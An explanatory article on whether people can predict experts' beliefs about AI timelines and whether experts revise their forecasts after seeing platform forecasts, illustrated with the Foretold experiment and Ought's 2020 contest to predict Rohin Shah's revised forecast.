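# Predicting experts' beliefs about AI timelines, and whether experts update on platform forecasts

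## What it means to predict an expert's belief, and to update on a forecast

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined level. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each survey and forecasting platform defines in its own way. Governments, funders and AI companies consult experts' timelines, though nobody can yet check them against the event. The first question is whether other people can predict what a particular expert believes about the date, or will come to believe. The second is whether experts change their own forecasts when someone shows them the combined forecast of a platform or of a group of skilled forecasters. Few studies have examined either question directly for AI timelines. Much of the evidence comes from AI questions with shorter horizons or from other fields, so it matters what each study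 measured.

### A timeline is a distribution

Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability to AGI before 2035, 30% to 2035–2044, 25% to 2045–2059, and 25% to 2060 or later, including never. People usually quote the median, which for her is 2045 because half of her probability lies before then. A colleague with the same median could put 45% before 2035, and would then see the matter as more urgent than she does.

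Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects distributions like these from its users. In one reading from 2026, its question about the "first general AI system" had about 1,900 forecasters and a displayed median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on another site, require a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. A related question about a "weakly general" system had a median of September 2027, about three years earlier. In an older reading of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), users together put 1.7% of the probability in the far tail, on dates after 2199.

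The platform combines forecasts into one Community Prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, it then takes the weighted median. This heavily favours recent forecasts, so with 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 44 have about two fifths of the total weight.

For dates, the platform has to combine whole probability curves. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) uses the simplest method, an equal-weight ensemble that its researchers built themselves from the forecasts of 442 Metaculus users. If M people submit densities f₁ to f_M, the ensemble is their average, (f₁ + … + f_M)/M. This average may not resemble anyone's forecast. If half the users expect AGI around 2028 and half around 2060, the combined median can fall between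 those dates, where nobody puts much probability.

The Community Prediction can also move even when no forecaster changes their mind. Metaculus gives an example with three forecasters, at 80%, 60% and 20%, whose Community Prediction is 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction drops to 50%. An expert who treats every shift in it as news about AI will sometimes be responding to a change in who is forecasting.

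### Present belief, considered belief, public statement

A prediction about an expert's timeline can be about what she believes now, what she would conclude after more thought, or what she will say in public on some later date. These can easily differ. Her median estimate for AGI might be 2035 today and 2031 after a month of reading, and she might tell a journalist next year that AGI is "some way off".

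Predictions of an expert's present belief are the easiest to test, because someone can ask her privately and compare her answer with the predictions the same day. The approach extends to groups. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get feedback within days on questions whose true answers won't be known for decades. Karger et al. rightly treat these scores as imperfect proxies for accuracy about the world, since a person can know exactly what AI researchers think without knowing anything about AI.

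Predictions of an expert's considered belief are harder to test, because she has to do the considering first. The organiser must fix how much work she does and keep the predictions from her until she has finished. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment on a researcher's judgments of claims, rather than on AI timelines, in which forecasters predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research. They did not know which claims she would examine, so they had reason to take care over all of them. Amplified forecasting is attractive because such predictions can stand in for the expert's own work. For example, she might check ten claims at random while forecasters cover a hundred. Ought's 2020 competition to predict the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's revised forecast applied a similar idea to a timeline.

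The test fails if the expert never delivers a usable conclusion. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked forecasters to predict one person's "informed prediction" of the computing power behind the largest machine-learning training run before 2030, which is a question about AI but not about timelines. Twenty-three people forecast, but the question resolved as Ambiguous, and Metaculus does not score such questions.

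A forecaster can understand an expert's beliefs and still fail to predict what the expert later says in public. The expert may say nothing, speak vaguely, or hold back because an employer would object. New AI systems may also change the expert's view in the meantime. A fair test therefore needs a date, a list of acceptable sources and a rule for interpreting imprecise remarks, all set in advance. Metaculus keeps pages of predictions by public figures, with a source and date for each, and accepts only statements from the figures themselves, not from their spokespeople. But the forecasting questions it links to these predictions often have different criteria from the predictions themselves.

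### Scoring a prediction when the outcome is a belief

The log score, a common measure of accuracy for probability forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. If an event happens, an 80% forecast of it scores ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, and a 100% forecast scores 0.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the log score's advantage over a simpler scheme that scores people by the probability they gave to the truth. Under the simpler scheme, someone who knows that a die has a 17% chance of landing on six does better by claiming 5%, which scores 0.80 on average, than by answering honestly, which scores 0.72. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The log score also penalizes confident misses heavily, because going from 99% to 99.9% gains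 0.009 when right and loses 2.3 when wrong. For a date, the score is the logarithm of the probability density at that date. This can exceed zero, so forecasts are judged by the difference between their scores on the same question.

An expert's belief, however, is a whole distribution. One fix is to average the log score over it. If she gives probability qᵢ to period i and the forecaster predicted pᵢ, the average is Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ. It reaches its maximum when the prediction matches her distribution exactly, and the shortfall from that maximum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

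KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

If the expert puts 50% on AGI before 2045 and the forecaster predicted she would put 80%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19, so researchers have to state which order they used.

A small divergence proves little if the expert had already published her view and then barely moved. Hence the no-change baseline, which predicts that her posterior (her forecast after the new evidence or arguments) will equal her prior (her forecast before them). Write q₀ for the prior, q₁ for the posterior and p for the prediction. The prediction beats the baseline only if

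KL(q₁‖q₀) − KL(q₁‖p) > 0

Suppose an expert moves from 50% to 60%, and the forecaster predicted 70%. The baseline, which repeats her old number, has a divergence of 0.020, and the forecaster has 0.023, a difference of −0.003. He predicted the direction of her change correctly but still did slightly worse than the baseline.

Metaculus's own "Baseline score" uses a baseline that is much easier to beat. It compares a forecast with a flat distribution over all outcomes, and almost anyone who has read the expert's last interview could do better than that. When predicting what an expert believes now, there may be no earlier forecast to copy. In that case, the sensible comparison is probably the typical view among similar experts.

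### Why she cannot foresee her own change of mind

The no-change baseline is hard to beat partly because of a rule of probability theory: a coherent forecaster's expected posterior equals her prior. For any claim A and any evidence e that she might see,

P(A) = Σ P(e) × P(A | e)

with the sum running over everything she might learn. Suppose she gives 40% to AGI before 2035 and is about to read a technical report. She thinks it equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging about progress, and an encouraging report would take her to 55%. A discouraging one must then take her to 25%, since the average has to come out at 40%. If she expected to average 45% after reading, she would have every reason to be at 45% already.

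The rule allows her to think her probability is likely to move in one direction, but not to expect it to rise or fall on average. For example, she can think it has a 90% chance of rising to 43%, provided that she gives the other 10% to a fall to 13%.

The rule also does not apply to medians, which are what this field mostly quotes. Suppose an expert will soon learn which of two theories is right. She gives 60% probability to the first, under which AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2040, and 40% to the second, under which it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2080 and 2120. Her median today is 2038. After the news it will be either 2035 or 2100, with a probability-weighted average of 2061. She can therefore coherently expect her median to move 23 years later on average, while thinking it will probably move three years earlier. When only medians are reported,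 a run of revisions in one direction is thus weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems.

An observer with other information is free of the constraint. If he has already read the report and found it encouraging, he should predict 55%. He may also have seen how similar experts reacted to it, or he may know that she is slow to change her mind, in which case she isn't fully coherent and her movement is partly predictable. The mathematics of the averaged log score fits this neatly. The best distribution for him to submit is his own average of the posteriors she might end up with, and if he knows only what she knows, and takes her to be coherent, that average is simply her prior. Forecasters who beat the no-change baseline over many questions must have known something that the expert didn't, or have spotted a flaw in how she updates. (Over a handful of questions they may just have been lucky.)

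This also connects the two questions about experts. If the expert believes the observer is good at predicting her conclusions, his 55% is evidence, and she should move towards it before opening the report. That would ruin the test of his skill, so the organiser has to hide the predictions from her.

### Weight of advice

The standard measure of how far someone moves towards another person's estimate is the weight of advice: the change she made, divided by the change that would have taken her all the way. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, applied it to students who guessed the dates of historical events, saw another student's guess, and then guessed again. The unit was years, as it is for timelines. With a first estimate of 2045, a platform forecast of 2033 and a revised estimate of 2042,

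(2042 − 2045)/(2033 − 2045) = (−3)/(−12) = 0.25

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) note that the formula makes the revised estimate a weighted average of the advice and her initial estimate, here 0.25 × 2033 + 0.75 × 2045 = 2042. Their model also distinguishes between people who decline advice, adopt it outright or compromise. A mean weight of 0.25 across four experts could come from all four making small adjustments, or from one adopting the advice and three ignoring it.

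If the platform's forecast equals the expert's first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. When the two are close, the measure can produce weights with no useful meaning. For example, an expert who starts at 2034, sees 2033 and moves to 2031 gets a weight of 3. Yaniv regards the measure as well defined only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of his cases.

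Comparing only medians can also miss a real update. The expert in the earlier example, who gave 20% before 2035 and 30% in 2035–2044, might reverse those two figures after seeing the platform. Her median would still be 2045, so her weight of advice would be zero, even though her probability of AGI before 2035 had risen by half. The KL divergence of her new distribution from the old one would be 0.04, which does reflect the change. Confidence can also change while the median stays the same. In six experiments on ordinary estimation tasks, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that advice close to a person's own estimate could make them more confident in it without changing it. For a timeline, that would mean a narrower distribution around the same median.

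Differing definitions also make it harder to interpret whether an expert has updated. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mainly drafted and human researchers fact-checked. An expert thinking of full automation may be right to ignore a platform forecast about a Turing test, even though her weight of advice would then be near zero.

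### Updating on a number, updating on reasons

An expert who sees "2033" on a platform learns that a group's combined forecast for AGI is 2033. How much she should update depends on how good she thinks the forecasters are and on how much they know that she doesn't. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is*, show that a rational person can give less weight to advice that is further from her own opinion if she knows her own competence better than the adviser's. If the platform's forecast is twelve years from hers, it is some evidence about when AGI will arrive, but also some evidence that the forecasters are bad at predicting it.

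A track record would help settle which. The Community Prediction has one on resolved questions, and Metaculus warns that users could get decent scores just by copying the forecast, so it hides the forecast at first on many tournament questions. No such record exists for AGI dates, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. An expert who defers to the platform on AGI dates is therefore assuming that its skill on shorter-term questions carries over.

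The expert can assess a forecast better when it comes with reasons. If the platform's users explain that they expect AI systems to automate AI research by a certain year, she can check whether she had thought of that and whether she believes it. She can also check whether their forecast relies on evidence she has already used. If she and the users all shortened their timelines because of the same benchmark result, treating their number as new evidence would count that result twice, and she couldn't tell this from the number alone. Yaniv suggests that people generally favour their own opinions because they have access to their own reasons but not to the adviser's. Karger and colleagues similarly expect probabilities without explanations to persuade few people.

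In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, Lewis argues that people should set their credences by an idealised expert consensus, and that their own impression of the arguments should in most cases count for "virtually nothing" beyond what any equally informed person's would. On that view, an expert should update on a well-made aggregate without waiting to be convinced by the reasoning behind it. With AI timelines, it is hard to decide whose consensus to use, since Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

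An expert's revised forecast is not enough to tell which kind of updating took place. A study could distinguish the kinds by showing one group of experts only the platform's forecast, a second group the forecast with the forecasters' explanations, and a third group nothing, then asking everyone to forecast again. The third group is necessary because people often change an estimate just because they are asked for it again.

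## The Foretold experiment: predicting one researcher's conclusions

In 2019, the team behind Foretold, an online forecasting platform, ran an experiment in which forecasters predicted one researcher's judgments of a set of claims. The claims came from economic history, so the results are not direct evidence about AI timelines. But the team had the researcher's views from before and after her research and hid the predictions from her in between, which made it possible to compare the forecasters with the no-change baseline.

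The researcher was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who is known for her "epistemic spot checks". In these blog posts, she checks some of a book's claims to decide how far to trust it. The organisers explain in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, published that December, that they chose her partly because many of her past evaluations were public, so forecasters could study how she tends to judge things.

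### Ten claims and a random check

Van Nostrand took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe since 1750, and added one about the reliability of the book as a whole. One of the ten was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe did. She rated each claim's importance to the book's thesis from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes setting a prior for each.

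Her priors were mostly distributions over her own later opinion. The organisers asked how likely she would think a claim was after ten more hours of research, and she answered with a distribution over probabilities from 0% to 100%. If she thought a claim was 60% likely but could imagine the research moving her estimate anywhere from 40% to 80%, her distribution would spread over that range.

Forecasters then had a few weeks to predict the curve she would give after about 45 minutes of research, and they wrote comments explaining their reasoning. One group of 19 came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. The organisers had met them through other forecasting platforms and effective altruism events (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Some were about as skilled as superforecasters, while others had little forecasting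 experience. Each received a base sum plus a payment proportional to how far they beat the group's average forecast.

Van Nostrand randomly selected the claims she would evaluate. This method can let one expert cover many more questions, but only if the payments rise too. Suppose a good forecast earns $5 if she evaluates the claim. If she evaluates 8 claims out of 10, the forecast is worth $4 on average. If the organisers add 90 more claims and she still evaluates only 8, it is worth 40 cents, which gives forecasters little reason to make it. Raising the payment to $50 restores the $4 average. Van Nostrand's workload stays the same, but the organisers' bill for each forecaster rises from $40 to $400. Because the evaluated claims are a random sample, the forecasters' accuracy on them is a fair estimate of their accuracy on the rest.

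The experiment barely tested this, because she evaluated eight of the ten claims. A forecaster who assumed she would check them all would have been nearly right. The organisers also report in a companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, that the forecasters cared most about which questions were interesting, and then about the payout. With a hundred claims, many of them dull, the payout would have to provide more of the motivation.

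Van Nostrand had six hours for the eight claims, or 45 minutes each on average, and she spent less on those whose answers quickly became obvious. Before she started, the organisers gave her the forecasters' comments with the predictions and general opinions cut out. On the British legal climate, for example, one forecaster had written that the claim seemed "more likely to be true than not", because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarchy and strengthened the merchants. She saw the part about the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution, but not the verdict. (It isn't hard to guess the verdict from what was left.)

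After she had settled on her estimates, the organisers tested how stable they were. She picked two of the eight claims at random and researched each for another three hours. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new estimates. The organisers found her highly consistent. Consistency matters because nobody can predict an expert well if her answers change from day to day, but rereading her own notes after a week is a fairly easy test of it.

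### The scores

The organisers averaged the 19 forecasters' final predictions and scored the average with a version of the log score. The average got about −0.5. Van Nostrand's own priors got about −4, as did a second group made up of online crowdworkers.

To give a sense of scale, the organisers compare −0.5 to putting 70% on something that then happens, and −4 to putting about 5% on it. These comparisons fit logarithms to base 2. But one of the organisers, replying to a comment on the companion post, wrote that the experiment used the natural logarithm, as Metaculus does. The scores translate into rather different probabilities depending on who is right:

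| | Reported score | Equivalent probability, base 2 | Equivalent probability, natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 forecasters from the mailing list | −0.5 | 71% | 61% |
| Crowdworkers | about −4 | 6% | 2% |
| Van Nostrand's priors | about −4 | 6% | 2% |

If the scores are in base 2, they become −0.35 and −2.8 in natural logarithms. The gap between the forecasters and the priors is large on either reading, corresponding to about 11 times as much probability on the right answer in base 2 and about 33 times with natural logarithms. The organisers warn that comparisons with yes-or-no events are only rough, since the predictions and the answers were whole curves.

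The forecasters easily beat the no-change baseline, but the baseline was poor. The organisers treat 0 as a perfect score, which suggests that the score was something like the negative KL divergence between the prediction and her final curve. If her final curve on a claim was bell-shaped with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a flat prediction, which gives equal probability to every value from 0% to 100%, would score about −0.9 in natural logarithms, or −1.3 in base 2. Either is far better than the baseline's −4. If this reading of the score is right, her three-minute priors were probably much too narrow, and someone who knew nothing about her or about economic history could have beaten them with flat predictions.

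The organisers considered a similar explanation. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, and they suggest this may be because the predictions helped mainly by adding uncertainty, which averaging two or three curves already does. They also noticed that mixing a flat distribution into the predictions would have improved them. Their other hypotheses are that the first person to predict on most questions happened to be one of the best, and that later forecasters stayed too close to the average shown on screen. The data aren't enough to tell which is right. Still, a score of −0.5 is better than the flat prediction's in the example above, so the forecasters probably knew something about what she would conclude, as well as being less overconfident.

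The comparison with the crowdworkers is harder to interpret. The organisers added this group after the main experiment, paid it about $15 an hour with bonuses for the top three, and did not tell its members that Van Nostrand had chosen the claims and would judge them. The crowdworkers also put in less effort, and none of them used the more flexible curves that protect a forecaster against large losses. The 95% intervals for the two groups' average scores overlapped for 80–90% of the run, but the mailing-list group still seems to have predicted Van Nostrand better, because both groups faced the same questions and it scored higher on every one. The reason could be skill, effort, or knowing whom it was predicting.

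Before this experiment, the team had run two smaller ones with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, and in those the forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's evaluations poorly. The organisers describe the third, successful attempt as an "exploration" rather than a proper experiment, in which they tried several ideas at once and made decisions as they went. For instance, they doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing that the scoring had been too harsh. They published all the data so that others could check for bias.

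### What it cost

The organisers estimated that a final prediction from the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly would have. The estimate is based on a survey of how participants valued their time, and excludes the time the organisers spent running the project.

To measure the benefit, the organisers treated the average of her final curve as the truth and measured how much closer the forecasters came to it than her prior had. They concluded that resources spent on the forecasters produced about 72% of the benefit that the same resources would have produced if spent on her. Together with the 120% cost, this implies that the forecasters supplied roughly 86% of the improvement that her own research did. The return on the crowdworkers was negative because they put less probability on her eventual average than her prior had, even though their log score was very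 slightly better than the prior's. The organisers think the crowdworkers were worse at guessing the centre of her curve but sometimes better at guessing its width, and the benefit measure counts only the centre.

These figures come from a first attempt, in which nobody tried to keep costs down. If the first two predictions contributed most of the result, a panel of three or four forecasters might have done nearly as well for much less money. But the organisers suspect that the early forecasters may have been unusually good, in which case a different panel of that size might not do as well.

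### The forecasts did not change her mind

After Van Nostrand reached her estimates, the organisers showed her all the predictions and the full comments, and told her she could revise. She did not revise any of the eight estimates.

This was a direct but weak test of whether an expert updates on a group's forecasts. It covered only eight claims, and an expert who changed one in five of her views on seeing such forecasts would still have about a 17% chance of changing none of the eight. The researcher had also already read the forecasters' sources and done her own research, so the only new information was how they had weighed the same evidence. Where their forecast was already close to her answer, she had little reason to change it.

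Another problem is that the forecasters were predicting her conclusions, not judging the claims. If she settled on 60% and saw that the group expected her to say 75%, she would learn that they had misjudged her or that she had reacted to the evidence unusually. She would not learn how likely they thought the claim was, since they might privately think it is false. In contrast, people who forecast AGI's arrival on a platform are trying to predict the event itself.

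The organisers suggest in the companion post that future forecasters could give both a prediction of the expert's view and their own opinion. Someone who predicts her accurately but still disagrees may know something she doesn't. A commenter replied that such a person may instead be biased or hold the belief out of group loyalty. One of the organisers accepted the point and said that predicting her well is only "minor evidence" that she should listen to the forecaster.

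Before her research, Van Nostrand would have done well to adopt the forecasters' prediction outright, because it was a much better guide to her eventual view than her own prior was. Once she had finished, the prediction was of almost no use to her. An expert who has worked on AI timelines for years is more like Van Nostrand at the end of the six hours, except that the expert may never have read the reasoning of a platform's users.

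The forecasters may still have influenced her, even though she refused to revise her estimates. She had read their comments before forming those estimates, and told the organisers informally that this saved her between nothing and an hour per question. The organisers acknowledge that this could have made the predictions partly self-fulfilling. A forecaster who expected her to endorse a claim could cite sources in its favour, and she would then read those sources among the first. The payment scheme discouraged forecasters from sharing information with rivals, yet several wrote detailed comments, perhaps because they knew she would see them. The organisers considered repeating the experiment on questions with known answers while keeping the comments from her, which would show how much the comments affected the results.

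### Predicting her, or repeating her research

Forecasters spent an average of about 30 minutes on each claim, with a 90% range of 10 to 70 minutes. A reader commenting on *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* pointed out that some of them must therefore have spent longer on a claim than Van Nostrand, who took 45 minutes. Three forecasters at the average would together have spent twice as long as she did. The reader objected that if the forecasters were all generalist researchers like her, the experiment showed only that several researchers can do one researcher's job, which is not an obvious way to scale anything up.

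The reply was that the number of minutes matters less than what else people could have done with them, and that it was worth learning that others could do her work. The organisers had also required only "some forecasting experience" of the forecasters, who may therefore have been easier to replace than she was. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to get research done, but it is less relevant to whether people can predict an expert's beliefs. A forecaster could have scored well without knowing anything about her in particular, by researching the claim competently and assuming that she would do the same.

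This difference matters for AI timelines. In forty-five minutes, a researcher can learn a good deal about French and British wages before the industrial revolution, and two careful people will often reach similar answers. That much research won't establish when AGI will arrive, and careful people who study the question still disagree by decades. To predict an expert's timeline, a forecaster has to know which arguments the expert finds convincing, and the Foretold experiment did not isolate that skill. Telling only half of the forecasters who the evaluator was, and keeping everything else the same, would have partly isolated it.

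Another commenter asked why a researcher with 100 questions shouldn't just hire ten people to answer ten each, and pay them based on how good their work looks. Judging research is usually easier than doing it. An employee can also be rewarded for telling the researcher that she is biased, whereas a forecaster paid for predicting her conclusions has to factor in her bias and gains nothing from a fact that she won't find for herself. One of the organisers agreed that forecasting was less flexible and would probably be expensive in the short run. But he expected forecasters to benefit from seeing the group's current estimate and competing against it, and thought that a standardised system could improve over time in ways that ordinary employment couldn't.

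Shared bias may also have helped the mailing-list forecasters. A commenter noted that they moved in similar circles to Van Nostrand and might make the same mistakes, such as rejecting conventional wisdom too quickly. Shared mistakes would make the forecasts less reliable about economic history but better at predicting her conclusions. This also suggests that the people best placed to predict an AI researcher's timeline are those who share the researcher's assumptions, whether or not those assumptions are right.

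The same commenter doubted that skill at predicting someone on one subject would carry over to another, where that person might rely on different knowledge and intuitions. The organiser who replied thought that people usually know the limits of their understanding of someone, and that good forecasters would widen their predictions accordingly. The experiment could not test either view because it covered only one researcher and one book.

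## Ought's 2020 competition to predict Rohin Shah's revised forecast

In July 2020, Ought's *Competition* applied the same idea to a question about AI. Readers of the forum LessWrong predicted how the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah would revise a forecast after reading their comments. Ought was a research organisation building Elicit, a tool in which people draw probability distributions. Shah worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and published the Alignment Newsletter, so entrants could read a good deal of his reasoning beforehand. He derived the forecast from an AI timeline, though it was not a timeline itself.

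### The question and why Shah chose it

The question was when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Shah defined this with an imaginary annual survey. Each year he would talk to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia, and judge three things about each person:

1. Is the person's work related to AGI?
2. Does the person broadly understand the main concerns of the AI safety community?
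3. Does the person agree that at least one of these concerns is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until it is solved?

He would then divide the number of people with three yeses by the number with a yes to question 1. The forecast was for the year this fraction would reach one half. If it never did, the answer counted as "after 2100", whether because AGI had killed everyone or because it had turned out to be harmless.

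The post did not define AGI, but it listed what Shah would have expected a researcher to understand in 2020. One item was reward gaming, in which an AI system scores well on its training measure without doing what its designers wanted. Another was instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources, to achieve those goals. The last was the difficulty of getting AI systems to learn human values.

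Shah chose the question because he thought that companies would adopt safer but costlier techniques only if senior AI researchers believed the risks were real, and that governments would also defer to prestigious experts. He was more interested in what influences the answer than in the date. He was never going to hold 2,000 conversations a year, so nobody could check the forecast against the event, and entrants could be judged only on how well they predicted his revised forecast.

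### From a 20-year timeline to 35% for "after 2100 or never"

Shah spent 30 minutes on his prior and wrote down his steps. He first put the chance that a majority already agreed at 0.1%, low enough to ignore.

Shah's median for AI with "roughly human-level reasoning" was 20 years away, or about 2040. He expected "warning shots", events that would make the dangers of AI more prominent, a few years earlier. He thought influential researchers would respond to these, and the rest of the field would follow within one to ten years. Since the warning shots would come a few years before 2040 and persuasion would take roughly as long, his median for majority agreement was also about 20 years away. By the same logic, an argument that moved his median for human-level reasoning ten years earlier would have moved his median for majority agreement about ten years earlier too.

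But that median assumed that researchers would eventually agree. Shah gave a 10% chance that no significant warning shot would come before superintelligent AI, perhaps because progress was too fast. He gave another 15% to persuasion failing, either because too few researchers changed their minds or because consensus took forever, which made 25% for "never". He also gave 10% to agreement coming after 2100, for example because AGI itself came later than that, for a total of 35% on "after 2100 or never".

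He put 25% on "never", which left 75% for agreement at some point. He assigned half of that to the first 20 years, rounding 37.5% down to 35%. Subtracting the 35% and the 10% for late agreement left 30% for 2040 to 2100. He then adjusted the curve in Elicit until it fitted these figures and looked roughly lognormal, with an early peak and a long right tail. His median over all outcomes, including "never", was therefore well after 2040.

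### The rules

Entrants could post arguments, sources and distributions in the comments, and submit a prediction of the distribution Shah would hold after reading everything. Shah stayed out of the discussion until the contest closed on 31 July, and planned to spend two to five hours on his revised forecast. He told entrants who found the question unclear to assume whatever they thought he would assume. One entrant gave a 75% probability that Shah would read "related to AGI" broadly enough to include the team behind the language model GPT, and Shah later confirmed that he did.

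Ought offered two $200 prizes, one for the submission closest to Shah's posterior by KL divergence and one for a comment that changed his thinking. Shah would rate each comment from 0 to 5, and a random draw would pick the winning comment, with each comment's chance proportional to its rating.

The two prizes conflicted because entrants were trying both to predict Shah's posterior and to change it. Someone who wrote a persuasive comment therefore had an advantage in predicting its effect. Entrants also had a reason to wait, as one commenter pointed out, because they could then read everyone else's arguments and place their prediction just to one side of a rival's. Ought replied that people could update their entries and that it would count the latest one.

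### How far Shah moved

Shah raised his probability of "already true" from 0.1% to 3%, and of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. Ought described the posterior as "a bit more optimistic than his prior and more uncertain". It is clearly more uncertain, but "more optimistic" can only refer to earlier dates, because his probability of majority agreement by 2100 fell from 65% to 60%.

These figures are enough for a coarse reconstruction with three bins: already true, later but by 2100, and after 2100 or never. The prior was 0.1%, 64.9% and 35%, and the posterior was 3%, 57% and 40%. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is

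KL = 0.03 ln(0.03/0.001) + 0.57 ln(0.57/0.649) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.35)

= 0.102 − 0.074 + 0.053 ≈ 0.08 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Because one of the terms is negative, they can't be read as shares of the total, but the divergence can be split another way. The rise in "already true" accounts for 0.073 nats, nine times as much as the 0.008 from Shah's shift of his remaining probability from "by 2100" towards "after 2100 or never". The rise contributes more because, although it was only about three percentage points, it multiplied the original figure by 30.

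The three bins don't show any movement between, say, the 2030s and the 2070s. Merging years into wider bins can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the full divergence was at least 0.08.

### The winning forecast

Ethan Perez won the prize for accuracy. He explained in a reply to the announcement that he had multiplied Shah's probability for 2020–2022 by four, raised 2023–2032 by 20% and 2033–2040 by 15%, and lowered everything after 2040 by 10%. Elicit then rescaled the result to add up to 100%.

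Perez assumed that Shah wouldn't change his prior much, and estimated the size of each change from how many comments argued for it and how many upvotes they had. Many popular comments argued for a higher probability before 2022, so he predicted the largest change there. He made little attempt to work out which arguments would convince Shah in particular.

He kept his own opinion separate from his prediction. In an earlier comment, he argued that majority agreement would come roughly five years later than Shah thought. But most of the other comments were more optimistic than Shah's prior, so he predicted that Shah would become more optimistic, even though he thought his own concerns outweighed the points in those comments.

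The figures for Perez in this table are rough estimates of his entry, based on his multipliers. They assume that about 1% of Shah's prior lay before the end of 2022, as commenters described it, and that Perez's fourfold increase also applied to "already true".

| | Already true | Later, by 2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's prior | 0.1% | 64.9% | 35% |
| Perez's prediction (reconstructed) | 0.4% | 68.9% | 30.7% |
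| Shah's posterior | 3% | 57% | 40% |

Perez expected the probability of "after 2100 or never" to fall, but it rose. He still won because, as Ought noted, he had lowered it less than the other submissions did. Nobody in the running for the prize seems to have predicted that it would rise.

Ought announced the winner without giving the divergences or comparing the entries with Shah's prior. On the three bins, Perez's divergence from the posterior is about 0.06, against 0.08 for the no-change baseline. His forecast was closer than the baseline on "already true" and further off on the far tail. His overall advantage is small, and dividing the years more finely could change it.

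Another entrant had warned that people were neglecting the difference between their own beliefs and Shah's. Some entries predicted huge updates, which he thought unlikely. He kept his prediction close to Shah's prior and put 5% on "already true", although his own probability was 10%. He was right that Shah wouldn't update much, and his 5% was close to Shah's eventual 3%, but he did not win.

The same entrant said he was roughly maximising his chance of first place rather than his expected accuracy. This made sense under the rules, because KL divergence rewards honest predictions when the payment depends on the score itself, but here second place earned nothing. An entrant whose honest prediction was nearly identical to someone else's could improve his chance of winning by submitting a different one, which would be closest if Shah updated in a less expected way. The entries are therefore an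 imperfect record of what people thought Shah would conclude.

### What moved him

After the contest closed, Shah replied to many of the comments and explained what had changed his mind. One entrant suggested that prominent researchers keep being asked about AI safety, which gives them a reason to read about it. This moved Shah slightly towards earlier dates. Perez had argued that researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards, were much more receptive to safety concerns than those working on language or vision. Perez had looked through the 100 most cited language researchers and recognised one who was probably sympathetic. Shah called this an important point he hadn't considered. He rejected a five-year delay across the whole distribution because he expected safety arguments to become better tailored to the relevant fields, but he accepted that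 Perez's point should lower his probability for the next five to ten years.

Two commenters thought Shah's probability of agreement in the near future was too low, and one of them believed that most AGI researchers already knew about reward gaming. Shah moved his forecast slightly towards earlier dates because both commenters talked to more AGI researchers than he did. He didn't move it far because he couldn't tell whether the commenters had considered all three of the ideas he wanted researchers to understand.

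Shah updated least on points he had already taken into account. One commenter argued that beliefs can spread in sudden cascades, as happened when offices closed early in the Covid pandemic. Shah agreed that this was important but had already allowed for it. Another commenter gave four reasons for optimism, including that 50% was a low bar and that there would be years of public discussion. The only one new to Shah was that younger researchers seemed more likely to have safety concerns.

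One commenter cited a survey in which 36% of 72 attendees at AGI workshops expected human-level AI to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Shah expected understanding to be harder to reach than agreement. He replied that many people will say safety is important without much understanding of why, so such answers were weak evidence about question 2 of his imaginary survey.

In his reply to the first of the two commenters, he also said it wasn't obvious how to update on an argument of the form "here is a consideration you have already thought about, so you should move in this direction". He would have found it easier to update if the commenter had ended with an absolute probability for the next few years. That would have shown him whether the commenter gave the consideration more weight than he already did, which a direction alone didn't. When an expert already knows the reasons behind a forecast,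 a bare number may be more useful to him because it may be the only new information.

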